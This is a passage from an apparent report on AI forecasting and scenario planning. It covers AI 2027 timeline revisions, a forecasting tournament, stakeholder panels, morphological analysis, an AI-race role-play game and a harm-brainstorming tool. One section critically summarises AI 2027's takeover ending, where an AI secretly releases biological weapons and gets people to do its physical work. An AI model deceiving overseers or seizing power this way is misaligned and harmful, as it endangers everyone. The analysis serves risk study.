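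The authors' forecasts then moved in both directions. After the February grading, a model adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff put the leap from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' dates had become only slightly earlier.

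On 10 November they made a much larger change. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the real speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under even their most aggressive model from less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%. All of them now think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

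So the group was right to take very fast progress seriously in April 2025, but its more precise forecasts were too fast for 2025 and then too slow for the autumn of 2026. A planner would have done better to prepare for a wide range of dates than to follow each revision. The November update also relies heavily on METR's report, and the group says it published the update quickly and may have made errors. Others also reacted to the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes similar changes of mind by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, though he adds that there are many sceptics.

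### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One team's record can't show how specialists compare with other people, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a broader test. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again before everyone submitted new forecasts. Participants could earn money for persuading others, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

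In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and neither materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody would be able to check the long-term forecasts for decades. Strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

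Some participants blame the format in comments on the institute's announcement. One says feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubts that written comment threads suit such complex subjects and would have liked calls. A third wonders whether strong team identities made people stubborn. An in-person workshop might do better, though the nuclear experts who discussed reactor costs at a workshop hardly changed their estimates either.

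Membership matters more in a scenario group when debate doesn't lead to agreement. The experts and superforecasters still disagreed after debating, so a panel made up mostly of experts would have reported a much higher risk than one made up mostly of superforecasters. An organiser who wants both views may need to ask for two scenarios, because a single scenario from a divided group would probably reflect the majority's view.

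Whether expertise caused the disagreement is less clear. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Participants who gave high odds of disaster from AI also tended to give high odds of disaster from biological and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their forecasts reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of a particular field. In the tournament, as in the scenarios, people's backgrounds are therefore hard to separate from their beliefs.

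Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute could score some of the short-term forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them were about AI's performance on competition mathematics (MATH), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

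| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is good evidence for including specialists in a group that has to judge how fast AI will progress. A health ministry that consulted only superforecasters in 2022 would probably have started preparing later than one that consulted only experts.

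Across all the scored questions, however, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were less accurate than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect rapid technological progress, which was more accurate for AI than for hydrogen.

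The people most worried about extinction forecast the next few years about as accurately as those least worried. A planner therefore can't use accuracy on the short-term questions to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. The scores are still a reason to ask many people, because the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

### Right about speed, incomplete about harm

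All four AI questions in the table concern what AI systems can do, not whom they harm. Most of the measures used to grade *AI 2027* are similar, covering test scores, revenue, computing power and the speed of research. A team could predict all of them correctly and still forget the patients who don't speak the language that the software handles best. Fast progress makes such an omission more harmful, because hospitals may adopt the software before anyone has time to notice the problem.

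Some important claims are also hard to grade. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argues that nobody can grade a prediction that a model is safe until something goes seriously wrong. A scenario could therefore gain a reputation for accuracy from its benchmark predictions while its account of whether AI shares human goals goes unchecked for years.

Forecasters who expect fast AI progress seem to have been less reliable on society and politics than on technology. The blog Second Thoughts quotes a co-author of *AI 2027* acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also expected human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction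 was that openly available AI models would fade away, which the scorecard argues matters for the essay's main claims about rivalry between countries. Both misses concern what people and governments do with AI, but they are only two, and the forecasters' critics have made plenty of their own.

Groups can cover even the danger they care about most in uneven depth. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then only two or three vague paragraphs on how humanity dies. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the main example, the AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The passage Wennerberg quotes covers all this in three sentences. Kaveh argues that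 moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that someone would notice the preparations for a worldwide attack.

A common reply is that nobody needs to predict a chess master's moves to know who will win. Kaveh rejects the comparison because a chessboard has none of the delays, shortages and accidents of the physical world. A more practical reply is that an AI could get people to do the physical work. The newsletter *Is AI optimism just hope and handwaving* (2025) notes that a mob boss can order killings from prison, and argues that AI's lack of a body is a credible protection only until about 2028. In *AI 2027*, governments that trust the AI let it build robots and factories for years before the attack. That answers much of the objection about materials, but it doesn't explain how nearly everyone could carry an infection without any laboratory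 detecting it.

This matters for planning even if Kaveh is wrong about the odds. A government that wanted to prevent the attack would need to know who could have detected the infection, which supplies the AI had to obtain and where an ordinary safety check might have stopped it. A virologist or a public health official could have helped the team answer those questions. But the team may have kept the details vague on purpose, since a realistic account of how to infect the world could help someone try it. In that case the vagueness was sensible, and the right role for a virologist was to review the draft privately.

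## Which methods bring in other people, and do they work?

Organisers who want a wider scenario group tend to start by inviting organisations. *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning* (Andersen, Hansen and Selin, 2021) examines how projects involve stakeholders, meaning anyone invited for their point of view. The researchers found 198 articles from 2003 to 2016 and narrowed them to 30 that described European projects in enough detail. Many were about land, water or energy, and none was about AI.

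Participants most often represented an organisation, such as a public transport body. Some projects also invited farmers, forest owners or residents who spoke for themselves. Only five of the 30 projects explicitly reported including citizens, and several of those citizens were prominent locally. A Swiss project on mountain farming recruited mainly teachers and pastors to represent the general public. A Portuguese project on a river basin invited teachers, leaders of environmental and women's groups, and presidents of student associations.

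Some teams chose all the participants themselves. Others asked the first people they chose to suggest more, which is easy but can limit the group to people who know one another. The climate project CLIMSAVE was more systematic. It defined categories of people who affect the topic or are affected by it, set a minimum number for each, and then looked for participants. A health ministry planning a workshop on AI in hospitals could likewise reserve two places for night staff and two for patients who don't speak the national language before anyone suggests names.

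Participants mostly helped at the beginning, by listing and ranking driving forces. Andersen and colleagues don't count how many projects let participants change the question itself, but few seem to have done so. Local people started two of the projects, one on farming in south-western France and one on the Austrian town of Korneuburg. In several others, participants helped define the problem or the goals. Some teams short of time or money presented nearly finished scenarios, so participants could question only small parts of them.

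The European Environment Agency went furthest in the other direction by giving a group of stakeholders full responsibility for writing land-use scenarios, while experts and modellers supported them. The participants felt strongly that the results were their own, and the organisers thought this responsibility made them look for common ground instead of repeating fixed positions. This helps cooperation, but a group eager to agree may also drop awkward ideas.

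### Choosing people by viewpoint

Inviting people from different professions doesn't guarantee different opinions. Cuppen (2013) reports in *Q Methodology to Support the Design and Evaluation of Stakeholder Dialogue* that it failed to do so in a Dutch project on energy from biomass (crops, wood and organic waste). In *Q methodology to select participants for a stakeholder dialogue*, Cuppen, Breukers and colleagues (2010) argue for finding out what people think and then choosing participants on that basis.

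The team collected about 200 statements about biomass from debates, reports and newspapers, and cut them to 60. It then interviewed 75 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and government. Each person arranged the 60 statements on a grid with 11 columns, from closest to their own view to furthest from it. The grid has few places at either end, so people have to decide what matters most to them. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then groups people who arranged the statements in similar ways.

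The analysis found six viewpoints. One was that new uses of biomass should stop until someone could guarantee that they were sustainable. Another was that small local projects should get support. The local-projects viewpoint and a third, "just do it, step by step," were missing from the main political debate at the time.

The team gave each viewpoint roughly equal weight in its 40 invitations, however many people held it. An equal share would be six or seven people per viewpoint, but only three of the 75 fitted the small-project viewpoint alone, so the team also used the interviews to find people who came close. At the workshops, people with similar views first worked out their arguments together, and mixed groups then challenged those arguments. The dialogue ended with three visions of the future and a pathway to each, so participants didn't have to merge their vision with an opposing one.

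All this takes a lot of time. The interviews, at 60 to 90 minutes each, took 75 to 112 hours in total before the first workshop. About 30 people eventually took part, but only 15, 17 and 11 came to the three workshops.

Cuppen also tested the dialogue's effect. Afterward, 11 people who had attended at least two workshops arranged the statements again, as did 12 people who hadn't taken part but had started with similar views. Average agreement with the six viewpoints rose among the participants and fell in the comparison group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Cuppen concludes that participants came to understand the range of viewpoints better.

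That may be right, but agreeing with a viewpoint isn't the same as understanding it. The organisers had also shown participants the six viewpoints repeatedly, so people may have learned to arrange the statements to match them. The test measured learning, not whether the dialogue raised any issue that a conventional group would have missed.

The method can only find viewpoints among the people it interviews. Those who wanted to halt biomass worried about food supplies and human rights in developing countries, but the respondents came from the Dutch debate, so the dialogue could represent people in those countries only through the concerns of others.

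For AI scenarios, the method's main attraction is that organisers can select participants by belief, independently of background. An organiser could give equal numbers of places to people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't, whatever their jobs. Some sceptics may decline, however, because they find the premise too implausible to discuss.

### Patients on expert panels

Health researchers often reserve places for people who have had the illness or treatment themselves. Some use a policy Delphi. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* explains that this method sets out a range of options, with reasons for and against each, instead of seeking agreement.

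Van Ngoc, Scholtes and colleagues (2025), in *Primary, secondary and tertiary prevention of long-term benzodiazepine receptor agonists use*, ran a study in Belgium on sedatives that many people take for longer than guidelines advise. They interviewed 24 professionals and 19 patients and drew 20 recommendations from the interviews. In the first online round, a new panel of 79 professionals and 32 patients rated how feasible each recommendation was and how much they supported it. Panelists could also suggest others, which the researchers combined into seven more recommendations. In the second round, 45 professionals and 17 patients rated these seven, judged whether conditions were right for each of the 27, and ranked their priorities.

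About a quarter of the final list therefore came from the panel rather than the interviews. The additions included group therapy for people coming off the drugs and research into why people are first prescribed them. An open text box is an easy way to let people add to someone else's list. But professionals outnumbered patients by more than two to one, so the new ideas may not have come from patients. Nearly half the patients and 43% of the professionals had dropped out by the second round.

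Patients are usually in the minority. *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes* (Niederberger and Sonnberger, 2025) examined 100 Delphi studies that included patients. Patients were clearly under-represented in 54 of them, and roughly equal in number to the other experts in only 13. The results were reported separately for each group in 26 studies, so readers of the rest can't tell whether patients disagreed with professionals. The balance can also change during a study. In one study of endometriosis, 33 patients and 23 clinicians answered the first questionnaire, but three patients and seven clinicians came to the final meeting.

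Patients may not have much influence even when they have their own panel. In *Setting Australian research priorities for child mental health clinical trials*, one panel was made up of people with lived experience and the other of professionals. An item became a priority only if both panels endorsed it. The table, calculated from the published percentages and totals, shows what happened to the 391 items.

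| | Professionals endorsed | Professionals did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lived-experience panel endorsed | 75 | 67 |
| Lived-experience panel did not | 1 | 248 |

Each panel had the same power to block an item, but the professionals endorsed far fewer items, so the final list of 75 was their list minus one item. The 67 items the professionals blocked included a proposal for trials that prioritise the voices of children and parents, which every member of the lived-experience panel had supported.

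The professionals may have had good reasons for their choices. Requiring both panels to agree makes sense for a funder, which can't pay for everything, but is less suited to a group looking for dangers it might have missed. If an item had needed only one panel's support, the list would have had 143 entries. A scenario group could check its stories against that longer list and vote only to choose its axes.

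The two kinds of panel sometimes give similar ratings. In *Development of mental health first-aid guidelines for depression*, a Delphi in Argentina and Chile, the share of each panel endorsing a statement differed by 7.4 percentage points on average in the first round. The gap reached 20 points for only 12 of the 172 statements. Including people with lived experience can still be fair in such cases, but it changes the ratings little.

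### Surveys and citizens' juries

A survey can collect stories from hundreds of people, while a workshop has room for a few dozen. The 156 writers in the 2023 survey about AI and the news received roughly £1,750 in total, or about £15 for each of the 119 usable stories, not counting the recruitment website's fees or the researchers' time.

Nobody can interrupt anyone in a survey like this, but the writers also can't question the prompt, learn from one another or object to how the researchers sort their stories. They supply material for scenarios that other people write. Surveys on this scale seem to have been rare in earlier scenario work. The closest example Andersen and colleagues found was a web-based game about food and health, with almost 2,000 players.

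A citizens' jury or assembly involves fewer people but gives them more time. Organisers usually choose members by lot, often adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the issue with facilitators and then make recommendations.

The best-measured example that Cuppen describes is a jury that chose between policies for a disputed road through a rainforest. Niemeyer had jurors sort statements before and after the jury met, and found that their views had changed significantly over the four days. There was no comparison group, so Cuppen cautions that outside events may have contributed. Even if taking part in the jury caused the change, the jurors were considering a road that already existed, which is easier to picture than hospitals run with future AI.

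A jury on AI would depend heavily on its briefing, which could suggest harms to jurors, as the introduction to the news survey may have done to respondents. A health ministry could ask jurors to list their worries before and after the briefing, to see which ideas came from its own experts. It could also let jurors call witnesses, such as a patient whom a hospital's software had placed too low on the waiting list. Twenty jurors meeting for four days would give up 80 days in total, so the ministry should probably let them change the question as well as answer it.

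### Attendance is not influence

In a Slovak forestry project, about 95% of the participants from minority groups had only a primary education. Bad experiences at earlier public meetings kept them from participating fully. One said, "they won't take our comments seriously anyway". Andersen and colleagues describe this case and warn more generally of what Rodegher calls "strawman participation".

Rodegher distinguishes between token, strawman and authentic participation. Token participants have no power over the decision. Strawman participants may have a formal say, but social or structural barriers stop them from using it. Authentic participation requires both the power to decide and the social capacity to take part.

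Rodegher observed a scenario workshop on sustainability and found that differences in status and relations between men and women affected who took part fully, even though scenario planning already includes steps meant to equalise participation. In *Effects of status on the exchange of information in team decision-making* (2000), a study of a team drawn from several organisations, managers likewise contributed ideas and opinions at higher rates than lower-ranking members.

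Rodegher then tested two possible remedies in a small pilot experiment, using a group task similar to scenario work. One was to acknowledge status differences openly, and the other was to have people brainstorm alone before they met. The results favoured brainstorming alone first, and concealing status rather than drawing attention to it. A pilot can't settle the matter, but it gives facilitators a reason to be careful about opening a session by telling people of different status that they are equals, however well meant.

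Status is hard to hide in a hospital workshop because people know one another and can recognize a consultant by vocabulary. Hiding it can also remove useful information. For example, anyone reading a note that says staff ignore the software's warnings at night would need to know whether the writer works nights.

People who do speak up may still lose control of what they said, and most of it may be left out of the published scenario. Andersen and colleagues note that university researchers often run a project, guide its discussions and revise its final text while also being experts in the subject. They can change the content without meaning to.

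### Protecting an idea after someone raises it

When members write down their ideas before any discussion, everyone sees what only one member knows, so it isn't lost at the first step. In the earlier model, the group recorded the night nurse's point only some of the time. Having her write it down first would restore the full benefit of inviting her, though the group could still vote against her point later.

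Anonymous rounds help with the next stage, when people judge the ideas. *Stakeholders' engagement in co-producing policy-relevant knowledge to facilitate employment* argues that online rounds give every group an equal voice because participants don't meet face to face. The Australian results show that anonymity isn't enough if the voting rule favours one side. Niederberger and Sonnberger recommend separate rounds with time to think, plain wording, and training for anyone who needs help with the statistics. They also advise against showing panellists how each group voted, because patients may defer to doctors, but suggest that researchers analyse the groups separately.

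Analysing patients' and professionals' votes separately can reveal disagreement that the overall result hides. Suppose 41 of the 45 professionals on the Belgian panel supported a recommendation but only three of the 17 patients did. Overall support would be 71%, which the researchers' rules would count as moderate consensus. If the two groups had equal weight, support would be 54%, too low for even weak consensus. Equal weighting can also be unfair, since it would give each patient more than twice as much influence as each professional. Publishing both figures would let readers see the disagreement.

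Anonymity stops panellists from asking one another what they meant. In a modified policy Delphi, they know who the others are and can meet to discuss the evidence. *Policy options to facilitate cancer genomic variant data sharing* describes one with 22 panellists. Sixteen were policy experts, and four took part as patients, relatives, advocates or others who contribute or use the data. An organiser could get some of the benefits of both anonymity and discussion by collecting anonymous answers before the meeting.

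As a further safeguard, the group can record why it dropped each idea. The entry for one of the nurse's notes might read: "Tired staff stop checking the software. Dropped at the ranking stage because members think doctors will catch its errors." An outsider can dispute that reason, which wouldn't be possible if the group just threw the note away. The record would also show whether the group left an idea out because it was outside the project's scope. It wouldn't include dangers that nobody raised, and none of the studies above tested whether keeping such a record improves the scenarios.

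### Objections to wider participation

One objection is that inclusion mainly serves whoever organises it. Poskitt (2018) cites well-known critiques arguing that the outcomes of participatory projects typically reflect the interests of the people who start them. *Power and Citizen Deliberation* describes critics of citizens' forums who similarly ask why political elites would hold them except for their own ends. A ministry could, for example, invite patients to make a finished plan look legitimate. The best evidence against this objection would be a case where participants got something the organisers didn't want.

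Reported successes don't always answer the objection, because they are often measured by something else. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Setting the social-ecological scene for the future* (2016) summarises a study of 23 participatory scenario projects, all of which improved stakeholder engagement. According to i2Insights' *Participatory scenario planning* (2022), the main aim is usually the process of working together, more than the scenarios themselves. Better conversation is valuable, but participants can have it and still all overlook the same danger.

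The burden on participants is easier to measure. One of the forestry projects that Andersen and colleagues reviewed invited 70 people to a half-day workshop, and 14 came. Many of the intended participants ran small businesses and couldn't spare much time for unpaid workshops. Another project had 57 people at its first workshop, nine at the second and 20 at the third. Participation in interviews was much higher, with only two of 40 people refusing in one case, but interviewees have no part in the later decisions.

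Organisers can reduce some of these burdens. For *Development of best practice guidelines for suicide-related crisis response and aftercare*, researchers paid people with lived experience a small sum for each questionnaire. i2Insights also identifies language barriers, and poor access to technology when meetings are online. An evening session with childcare might matter more to a hospital porter than help with either.

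Critics also worry that non-specialists will produce stories that couldn't happen. Andersen and colleagues found this concern in projects led by local people, and some participants in two European water and climate projects said they had estimated figures for a computer model without knowing enough about the subject. AI scenarios are at least as vulnerable, since a small technical confusion can make every later date wrong. Specialists could check what is feasible while affected people describe the harm. But if the specialists can delete whatever they find unlikely, the result may resemble the Australian list, so they should have to give a reason for each deletion that others can challenge.

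Inviting other people to take part can also bring in the best-organised interests. Officials, scientists, students and representatives of organisations are easier to recruit than farmers or shopkeepers. A project in Greenland chose participants partly because they were already active in public debate. In a consultation on AI, a software company, a trade union and a campaign group can each send a salaried employee, while a person wrongly refused benefits has to take a day off. Quotas and paying participants make this less likely, though the same few patients' associations can still fill a quota for patients every time.

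Scenario groups can't recruit people who aren't born yet, so someone has to speak for them, and that person's own values will affect what they say. Appointing a member to do this may not work well. In experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, groups produced fewer good solutions when the organisers assigned someone to argue a minority view than when a member dissented without being asked. Young people will live with the consequences for longer than most officials, but they have no special knowledge of what people will want in 2150. Scenario groups are unlikely to forget future generations, because AI safety researchers already talk about them a great deal, but future people can't correct anyone who gets their interests wrong.

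## Which methods widen the search without changing the group?

Organisers can't always invite new people, because the work may be secret, the deadline may be too close, or the people concerned may not exist yet. But existing members can search more systematically, play other people's roles or ask a language model for ideas. These methods help find blind spots if they can turn up a danger that no member would otherwise have thought of.

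### Every combination of a few dimensions

In morphological analysis, which UK officials used for their 2023 scenarios, a group divides a problem into dimensions, lists several possible values for each, and removes the combinations that don't make sense. Suppose a health ministry chooses three dimensions for AI in hospitals:

| Dimension | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
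| Accuracy compared with doctors | Lower | About the same | Much higher |
| The AI's role | Answers doctors' questions | Recommends treatment for every patient | Orders treatment without a doctor's approval |
| Checks | None | Monthly audit | A doctor checks each decision before it takes effect |

Three dimensions of three values give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Members don't have to judge each one separately, because two values that can't go together rule out every combination that contains them both. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, distinguishes three kinds of reason for rejecting a pair, and the ministry could use all of them:

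- The pair is a logical contradiction. An AI can't order treatment without a doctor's approval if a doctor checks each decision first. This removes three combinations, one for each level of accuracy.
- The pair is highly implausible in practice. Members may think that no hospital would let an AI order treatment alone if it were less accurate than doctors. This removes two more.
- The pair is unacceptable. The ministry may refuse to consider an AI that orders treatment alone with no checks. This removes another two.

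Twenty combinations remain after the check. Ritchey says it can typically remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations, but this example has few dimensions and few conflicts.

Only the first of these removals is safe. A hospital that is short of doctors might well buy a cheap, inaccurate system and let it work alone at night. Members who find that implausible will delete one of the futures they most need to plan for, just as a majority can vote down a lone nurse's idea. Ritchey advises using value judgements carefully and labelling them clearly. A cautious group could start by removing only the logical contradictions, which would leave 24 combinations, and then write down its reasons for any later cuts.

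The method can show members a future that none of them had in mind. In one of the 20 combinations, the AI is much more accurate than doctors but only answers their questions, and nobody checks the results. Members who think this through may realise that patients could die because their doctor didn't ask the AI. A group could easily miss this risk, because most discussions of medical AI are about people trusting it too much.

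But the method only combines dimensions the group has already thought of. None of the three above concerns which patients the AI serves badly, so a group could work through all 27 combinations without considering people who don't speak the national language. A fourth dimension with three values would bring the total to 81, but someone has to suggest it. A published checklist such as the MIT AI Risk Repository can help if members consult it before they choose the dimensions.

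### Fifteen million combinations

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used morphological analysis to map the risks of advanced AI. The researchers chose 14 dimensions, including how fast AI improves, who develops it first, how strongly countries compete and how well international rules work. Each dimension had three or four possible values, which gave 15,116,544 combinations.

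The researchers surveyed people at universities and AI companies, risk analysts, and members of AI safety forums. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each value was and 42 for how much impact it would have. Some experts found impact harder to judge because it required more speculation. The researchers averaged the ratings for pairs of values and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups with similar scores. They wrote four futures from these groups.

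In "Balancing Act", the mildest scenario, countries turn inward and AI improves slowly. In "Accelerating Change", technology companies grow more powerful than governments. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited AI systems together become hard to control. In "Emergence", the most severe, an arms race leads to a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

Unlike in the hospital example, Kilian and colleagues filtered pairs of values, such as human-level AI and a competitive transition, rather than complete futures. Removing redundant and inconsistent pairs left 1,120 pairs, not 1,120 of the 15 million possible complete futures. Sorting by score also tends to group mild values together and severe values together, so it could hide mixtures that morphological analysis is good at finding, such as a sudden leap in AI under strong international rules. Some mixtures did survive, including "Accelerating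 Change", which has fairly good safety standards despite rivalry between groups of countries.

None of the 14 dimensions is about who gets hurt, so the 15 million combinations can't differ on that. Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean are grouped as one option for where advanced AI is first developed. Respondents rated that option unlikely, and the four futures start in the West or Asia.

The survey couldn't correct this, because respondents rated someone else's list. In forum comments that closely match the project, a user named Kakili, apparently Kilian, describes compiling the dimensions and then asking readers to rate them. Kakili also mentions getting a lot of criticism of the survey and having too little time to refine it. The project therefore used dozens of people's judgements of likelihood and impact, but far fewer people's ideas about what to include.

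A more recent, related method starts from known dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six commonly discussed risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm. The six include environmental risk, which the audited passages of *AI 2027* and the UK scenarios leave out. A scenario group could use a grid like this to look for combinations that no known risk fits, and ask whether each is impossible or just unexplored.

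### Choosing a few futures that differ

Twenty scenarios are too many to plan with, so the ministry has to choose a few. It could hold a vote, as the UK officials did, or have a computer choose the set whose two most similar scenarios are as different as possible.

The simplest measure of distance is the number of dimensions on which two scenarios differ. Suppose the ministry wants three of these four:

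| Scenario | Accuracy | Role | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower | Answers questions | None |
| B | About the same | Recommends treatment | Doctor checks each decision |
| C | Much higher | Orders treatment | Monthly audit |
| D | Much higher | Recommends treatment | Doctor checks each decision |

B and D differ on one dimension, C and D on two, and every other pair on all three. The smallest distance between any pair is therefore 3 in the set ABC, 2 in ACD, and 1 in both ABD and BCD, so the rule selects ABC.

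The smallest distance is a better guide than the average, which can hide near-duplicates. The distances in ABD average 2.33, even though B and D are almost the same story. A set in which every pair differed on two dimensions would average only 2, but each scenario would add something.

With 20 candidate scenarios there are 1,140 possible sets of three, and a computer can check them all. If there are millions of candidates, it can instead start with one scenario and repeatedly add the candidate that is furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. This is quick and usually gives a varied set, though not always the best one.

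The rule stops members from choosing several versions of the future they expect, but it favours extremes, which may be unlikely. It treats every dimension as equally important unless somebody assigns weights, and patients may disagree with the ministry's weights. It also can't find anything new. Two scenarios that differed only in which patients the AI harmed would have a distance of zero, because no dimension records that.

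### Playing a government or a company

In role-play, group members make decisions on behalf of someone else. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours.

Players form four teams, usually the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others will do. It can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

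Five of the 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences. The other 38 were arranged by existing groups, including university courses, student societies, think tanks, four AI companies and two insurers. Most of the in-person games were in the UK or the US. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The players were mostly young, well educated and fairly affluent.

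Many players knew about the dangers of AI, and teams playing companies often lectured governments about them. Yet no team delayed releasing the most powerful AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Role-play may therefore show how people behave under competitive pressure, which is hard to learn by asking them to list dangers. But players may also have taken more risks because nothing real was at stake.

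The organisers changed their minds too. They became much more worried that a country losing the race would attack the leader, after seeing this happen in quite a few games. They also noticed that players resisted the idea of one company becoming rich enough to control the future, and suggest this could be a blind spot. They point to the East India Company as a precedent for that kind of dominance.

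Other results partly reflect the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments usually reacted too late, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The study consists of reflections by three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper. They acknowledge being similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Of the 43 games, they filled in the documentation form for only 17 and wrote reports for clients on about a quarter.

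### What players can't act out

Taking on a role doesn't give a player the knowledge that goes with it. Many players, mostly from the US and Europe, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. Teams playing China tended to take AI safety seriously, but this mainly shows what the players believed about China.

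Players also brought their own interests to their roles. Those with technical backgrounds often focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to rules and markets. A doctor who plays a patient in a hospital exercise may notice how little say the patient has, but will probably still explain the symptoms like a doctor.

The game has no team for workers, patients, smaller countries or the public. Voters appear only through elections, which the facilitator settles using dice and knowledge of events in the game. The designers left such teams out because they found in early versions that teams without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

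Excluding people who lack power makes sense in a game about who controls AI, but they may be at risk because they lack power. A hospital exercise could include a team of patients who report how each decision affected them, even if they couldn't change it.

Role-play can still turn up something that no member would have thought of, because events result from several teams' choices. One team's secret project may provoke an attack that neither side planned. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't show how often the games produced a new danger, because the study doesn't compare the dangers players listed beforehand with those they listed afterwards. Future games could easily add this comparison.

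### A tool that suggests harms

AI tools can add ideas from outside the group. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who build AI applications by writing instructions for a language model. The tool compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and shows the most similar cases. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, who might be affected and how they might be harmed. The suggestions appear as a branching diagram that the user can edit. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram.

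The researchers tested both versions of Farsight with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an AI that summarises emails. They then used Farsight, Farsight Lite or a guide made from existing resources to examine an AI that detects toxic comments. Finally, they listed harms without help again, this time for an AI that summarises articles.

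| Resource used in the middle task | Participants | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Existing guide | 14 | −0.14 |

The increases for both versions of Farsight were statistically significant. In a separate comparison, 28 participants used the guide and one version of Farsight on different tasks, and collected about four more harms with Farsight. That comparison gives Farsight an advantage, because participants could include harms that its language model had written. The results in the table are better evidence of learning, because nobody had help with the final list.

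A resource that helps people list more harms doesn't necessarily help them list better ones. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms without knowing which resource had produced them. Their ratings of likelihood and severity didn't differ significantly between resources. But the raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. None of them took part as someone the applications might harm, although Wang and colleagues recommend involving such people in future.

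Farsight changed how participants thought. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from how people would use the application. The tool was especially good at getting them to consider people affected indirectly. One participant's attention moved from "protecting the AI company" to the people using its product.

Farsight also surprised many participants by suggesting that personnel departments might use the toxic-comment detector to screen job applicants. One participant combined two of its other suggestions, that moderators would use the detector to remove hate speech and that hate groups would use it to find recruits, and came up with the new idea that hate groups might send moderators death threats.

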